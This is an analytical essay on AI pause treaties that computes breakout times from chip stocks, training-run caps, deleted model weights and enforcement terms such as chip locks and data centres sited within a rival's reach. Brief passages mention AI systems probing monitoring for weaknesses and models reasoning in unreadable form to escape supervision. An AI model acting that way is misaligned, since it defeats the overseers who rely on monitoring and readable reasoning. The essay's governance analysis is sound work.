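The rival would have to act almost immediately because, with 16 million chips, a party that had prepared in secret could finish the computing within nine days of withdrawing. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with monitoring systems that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any action. That would protect countries against a mistaken or hostile shutdown, but if approval took two weeks, the prohibited model could be finished before anyone shut down the chips.

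## Setting limits to reach a target breakout time

Governments that know how much warning they need can run the calculation backwards, from a breakout time to the number of chips a party may hold:

Permitted stock = target run ÷ (useful speed per chip × (target breakout time − fixed delay))

Suppose the parties want a breakout time of two years, or 730 days. A fixed delay of 60 days leaves 670 days for computing. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run needs about 14.5 million chip-days, so a party's whole stock can be at most about 21,600 H100-equivalents.

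That limit is too high if methods keep improving after the party leaves. If they improve threefold each year, a party could wait 11 months, train for another 11 with better methods, and finish within two years using only 15,800 chips. If the whole fixed delay overlapped with the wait, the limit would have to drop to about 13,200.

Progress before the party leaves has a much larger effect. After three years of progress at the same pace under the agreement, the target run is 27 times smaller, and the permitted stock falls from 21,600 chips to 800.

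The table gives the permitted stock for other target times. The figures are illustrative and based on the usual chip speed, a single run using every chip, no deliveries, no saved model and a fixed delay of 60 days. The last column is also based on methods improving threefold a year while the agreement holds and then not improving further.

| Target breakout time | Methods never improve | Methods improve threefold a year after withdrawal | Withdrawal after three years of threefold gains |
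|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47,400 | 47,400 | 1,760 |
| 2 years | 21,600 | 15,800 | 800 |
| 3 years | 14,000 | 5,300 | 520 |

Later progress in methods does not change the limit for a one-year target, because a party that can finish within a year gains nothing by waiting. Raising the target from two years to three cuts the limit to a third, because the party can spend the extra year waiting for methods that are three times as good. If methods improve sixfold each year instead, the limit of 15,800 falls to 7,200 and the limit of 800 falls to 100.

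Deliveries of new chips can undo any of these limits. A party that started with no chips but received about 2,000 a month would also finish in two years. That is roughly a thousandth of what the world now adds each month, so a two-year target requires controlling chip factories as well as stocks.

### Comparison with present holdings

A stock of 21,600 H100s would cost about $675 million at 2025 prices and is about a third more than the 16,384 chips Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Under this limit, the United States could keep 0.2 percent of the roughly 10 million H100-equivalents on its territory, and China could keep 0.8 percent of its 2.8 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, and they would have to share the American allowance.

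Hidden chips also count towards the limit, and they could exceed it by themselves. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, about a third of the country's total. That is 30 times the two-year limit. A forecaster who worked on Plan A, the scenario of a negotiated slowdown, has a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing. That would be 80,000 chips if about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, the higher of the earlier estimates. With 80,000 chips, China could break out in about eight months even if it declared none. To guarantee two years, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.8 percent of the world's chips, because one party might hold all the rest.

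### Why a training-run cap is not enough

No training-run cap can raise breakout time to two years while a party has a million usable chips. Such a party breaks out in about 75 days, and lowering the cap to zero would not change the computing time. Breakout would take two years only if the target run were 46 times larger or the fixed delay grew from 60 days to 715. A cap might lengthen the delay by leaving engineers out of practice, but nobody has evidence that it would add almost two years.

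A training-run cap is still useful alongside a chip-stock limit, because without the cap a party with 21,600 chips could lawfully complete more than half of the target run in the year before it withdrew.

### A pause defined by breakout time

A proposal published online in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would base an AI pause on breakout time, the time a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. Its author argues that governments should set the permitted level low enough to make that time acceptably long. The author prefers this approach to several other ways of defining a pause, including a freeze at the current frontier, a ban on stated dangerous capabilities, and limits on chips or training runs.

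The author expects the last 20 percent of the way to a dangerous capability to take less time than the 20 percent before it, because AI helps build its successors. A threshold set just below that capability might therefore leave no time to catch a violator.

The author wants a breakout time of at least two to three years. The endpoint is an AI system that can improve itself without human help, one that can help someone carry out a biological attack, or both. The author estimates that AI developers are only one to two years from full self-improvement at current rates, so a freeze at today's frontier would not be enough.

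Governments could lengthen breakout time by restricting models, chips or both. In one example, a pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as one that permits only Anthropic's weaker Fable 5.0 but twice as many chips. This agrees with the stock formula if the weaker model leaves twice as much computation to do, but nobody has measured whether it does.

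The author's instinct is to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Customers use these models through the companies' servers and have no copies, so destroying the weights would set everyone's starting point back. It would also stop rivals from training their own models on these models' answers. But the starting point could go back no further than the best model anyone can download, which the author estimates is six to eight months behind the frontier.

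By those rough estimates, if the frontier is 12 to 24 months from the dangerous level, the best downloadable models are about 18 to 32 months from it. Destroying every closed model would therefore give a pause of less than three years, and perhaps less than two. Cuts in chips or research would have to make up the difference. The developers would also remember how they built the destroyed models, and a single hidden copy of the weights would put its holder back at 12 to 24 months from the dangerous level.

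The time gained by destroying saved model weights depends heavily on how many chips a party has. Suppose a saved model leaves only a tenth of the target run to do. A party with 21,600 chips would break out in 127 days with the model and 730 days without it, but the model would save a party with a million chips only two weeks. Destroying weights therefore delays breakout substantially under a low stock limit but very little under a training-run cap.

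The proposed threshold would also be adjustable. If someone leaked a method that improved efficiency by 20 percent, the authority running the pause might order the best permitted model destroyed and fall back to the one before it. If someone released a powerful model for anyone to download, nobody could recall it, so the authority would lower the chip limit instead. In the stock formula, a 20 percent gain in efficiency would lower the two-year limit from 21,600 chips to 18,000, and a released model that left only a tenth of the training run to complete would lower it to 2,160.

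Adjusting the limits works only for advances the authority knows about. It would not account for a method that one government had kept secret, which is the kind of advance most likely to help a violator. Each order to destroy models or chips would also give the parties another chance to refuse.

### Whether the target follows from its reasons

The author aims for an estimated breakout time of two to three years. The true breakout time should be at least one year so that slow institutions can react, and the estimate needs a margin for error because AI progress is hard to predict.

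The margin for error supports a three-year target better than a two-year one. The author would rather plan for three years and get one than plan for one year and get four months. The same threefold error would turn a two-year plan into eight months.

Real errors could easily be larger, since informed people can disagree about the size of the target run by a factor of ten. If training a dangerous model took a tenth of the assumed computation, a party with 21,600 chips would break out in about four months. To guarantee a breakout time of a year despite such an error, governments would have to limit each party to about 4,700 chips, which would make the nominal breakout time eight and a half years.

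The one-year minimum is less well supported. The author calls it somewhat arbitrary and notes that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. Governments can call a meeting in a day if they are alarmed enough, so detection and response times would be a better basis. A year is enough if detecting a violation takes six months and responding takes five. It is also longer than Gan's shortest workable window of 6.89 months, though that figure depends on invented payoffs. The proposal's method is sound, but its number is a judgement about how much error to allow for, and the calculations here suggest allowing for more.

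### Plan A's case for more chips

Plan A would let chip stocks grow enormously. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported when the plan was released in July that its authors think people can delay superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) until the world is ready, but do not think people can prevent it. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would.

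One of the plan's authors argues that the time gained from a slowdown does little by itself to make AI safer, and that researchers should use it to study increasingly capable systems and to get those systems to help with safety research. Capabilities therefore have to keep rising, through either better algorithms or more computation. The argument for more chips is that inspectors can count and guard them, whereas algorithms are information and leak to secret projects.

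More computation also makes it possible to use safer methods that are less efficient. Today's models often reason in written words, which people can check for signs of bad intentions. A model that reasoned in numbers no person could read might be more efficient but harder to supervise. The parties could ban the unreadable method and use extra chips to reach the same capability with the readable one. Under a limit of 21,600 chips, they could do little of this.

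The same author personally estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future if people carry out Plan A well for the full ten years, 50 percent under ten years of a simple slowdown enforced by harsh limits on computing, and 20 percent with no slowdown. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent.

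The drawback is that the race would be much faster if the deal failed. If chip stocks grow a hundredfold, the computing part of breakout time shrinks to a hundredth for any given target. Forethought points out a similar problem with algorithms. Under Plan A, companies must publish new methods, and regulators then decide which are too dangerous to use. A party that left the deal could start using all the banned methods at once. If these amounted to two years of threefold annual gains, the computing needed for the target run would fall to a ninth on the day the party withdrew.

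### Data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A addresses this by making the added chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal broke down, neither country could defend its distant sites, so each would have reason to destroy them as it left to keep its rival from capturing them. One of its authors argues that placing the sites further from the rival would increase the risk that the countries would fight over the chips, or that nobody would bother to destroy them. According to Forethought, the chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running.

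Each side would keep a smaller agreed reserve in storage, unused until then. The reserves would match the balance before the deal, with 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. Kokotajlo says the aim is to return to the position before the deal.

That position falls far short of a two-year breakout time. For example, applying these shares to the same 16 million H100-equivalents would give the United States a reserve of 12.8 million and China about 1.3 million. The United States could then finish the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in 61 days and China in 71, including the fixed delay. A deal signed around 2030 would probably start from much larger stocks. Even if every added chip were gone within an hour, Plan A would only restore a race at its old speed. A two-year breakout time would require each reserve to hold no more than 21,600 chips.

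### The odds of failure

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports the plan's own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, the chance would be about 18 percent in the first three years, by which time chip stocks would have grown about a hundredfold. History gives some support for pessimism. Astral Codex Ten cites the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted a few decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, and the Iran deal, which barely lasted two years.

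One author estimates a risk of around 20 percent that a secret project overtakes AI development under the deal, or comes close enough to force the other parties to react. The project's modelling gives about a 10 percent chance that a secret project builds AI better than the top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The two figures do not conflict, because the lower one covers a narrower event. The same author thinks a secret project would lead to slightly worse outcomes than a breakdown of the deal, but ranks breakdown as the larger risk because it is much more likely.

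Friedman mainly objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy needs. Plan A's authors put the chance of anything like it happening at between 3 and 20 percent, depending on who is asked and when. Those odds are little evidence of whether the terms would work once governments had signed them.

### What the siting plan assumes

For the remedy to work, the other parties must detect a violation, be willing to destroy the data centres, and succeed in doing so, all within days. Forethought doubts each of these conditions. A violator could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. It could also copy its model weights and new methods out of the data centres just before they were destroyed, and so start the next race with a lead.

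A violator might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and fly in troops to defend the sites. To prevent this, Forethought suggests barring each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. Enforcement would be harder if a third power such as Europe reached the frontier and placed some data centres near the United States and others near China. Neither country could destroy all of Europe's computing alone, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy the data centres near it.

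Forethought worries most about whether countries would be willing to enforce Plan A. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from attacking because the other would retaliate, but under Plan A a country that discovers a violation must destroy its rival's data centres knowing that it will lose its own. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could rebuild them, and these might by then make up most of the economy. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American controls on chip exports, and the pressure against destroying an economy would be far stronger.

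China would have another reason to hesitate. In the scenario's last year, it has a bit more than half as much computing power as the United States. After both sides fell back on their reserves, it would have a tenth as much. If the United States cheated, China could punish it only by giving up most of its own relative strength.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. That would remove hesitation, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. Governments unwilling to give the order themselves would probably also be unwilling to let an AI system make the decision.

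Another reason to start with few chips is that this choice is easier to reverse. If a strict limit on hardware turns out to be unnecessary, the parties can build more data centres later. If they build first and then find that they can't destroy the chips quickly, they must persuade owners to give up very valuable equipment. This is why Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first. The argument is stronger for a government that wants a long breakout time, because only a low chip stock provides one without anyone having to act in a crisis.

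### How many days other terms add

Negotiators can compare the remaining terms by how much breakout time each adds. The next table shows this for a party that has a million H100-equivalents and withdraws openly, with the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP target and the usual assumptions. If the party stores or dismantles chips, it keeps 21,600 in use.

| Term | Breakout time from the announcement | Days added |
|---|---|---|
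| None | 75 days | – |
| Four months' notice, which the party honours | 135 days | 60 |
| Storage at home, 30 days to reinstall | 104 days | 29 |
| Storage at home, 150 days to reinstall | 221 days | 146 |
| Dismantling | 730 days | 655 |
| Locks that other parties control, which stop all but 21,600 chips at once | 730 days | 655 |

The four-month notice period that Finke recommends adds only two months to breakout time, because a departing party can complete its 60 days of preparation before the notice expires. It adds nothing if the party cheats. Finke chose a short period so that members could leave quickly, but a government worried about breakout would want a longer one. Finke warns that if an agreement has a fixed end date, developers who expect it to lapse could likewise use the remaining time to prepare, and that the parties might have to restrict those preparations too.

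Kokotajlo suggests an earlier and milder step, a rule requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing to serve customers and 20 percent for research. If the party in the table needed 30 days to convert the serving chips to training, this rule would add about 24 days to its breakout time.

Storing chips adds almost one day of breakout time for each day the party needs to reinstall them. Iran's centrifuges went into monitored storage on its own territory. Doing the same with chips would mainly provide an early warning, since inspectors would see the party break the seals. Storage in another country would add far more time if the host refused to return the chips. Dismantling adds the most without depending on anyone's later cooperation, but the parties can't undo it if they decide the limit was too strict.

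None of these terms offsets algorithmic progress. To offset it, the parties have to lower the limit itself on a schedule. In the next illustration, methods improve threefold each year until the party withdraws and then stop improving.

| Years under the agreement | Breakout time with the limit fixed at 21,600 | Limit that preserves two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 730 days | 21,600 |
| 1 | 283 days | 7,200 |
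| 2 | 134 days | 2,400 |
| 3 | 85 days | 800 |

By the third year, the schedule adds 645 days to the breakout time. If chips last five years and the parties may not replace them, wear would remove about a fifth of the stock in the first year, which offsets only a 1.25-fold gain in methods. The parties would have to surrender chips to make up the rest of the cut. Automatic cuts would spare them a new negotiation every year, and an authority could still adjust the schedule if progress was faster or slower than expected. The chip limit would fall over time, whereas Finke expects the parties to raise a training-run cap in steps as AI becomes safer. The schedule would not reduce hidden stocks, so one that was tolerable in the first year could be far too large by the third.

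Locks that other parties control could let a country keep its chips in use and still give two years of warning. Finke describes proposals in which members hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any member can halt development by withholding its key. In his own recommendation, he assumes that no such system exists and that members comply mainly to protect their reputations.

The locks would have to disable nearly all of a party's chips soon after it began a run. To leave it with no more than 21,600 working chips, they would have to stop 97.8 percent of a stock of one million, or 99.8 percent of the 10 million in the United States. If a party had prepared in secret and the others withheld their keys seven days after it began computing, it would already have completed almost half the run. It could then copy out the partly trained weights and finish on 21,600 unlocked chips in about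 11 months. If the others waited until the fifteenth day, the run would be complete.
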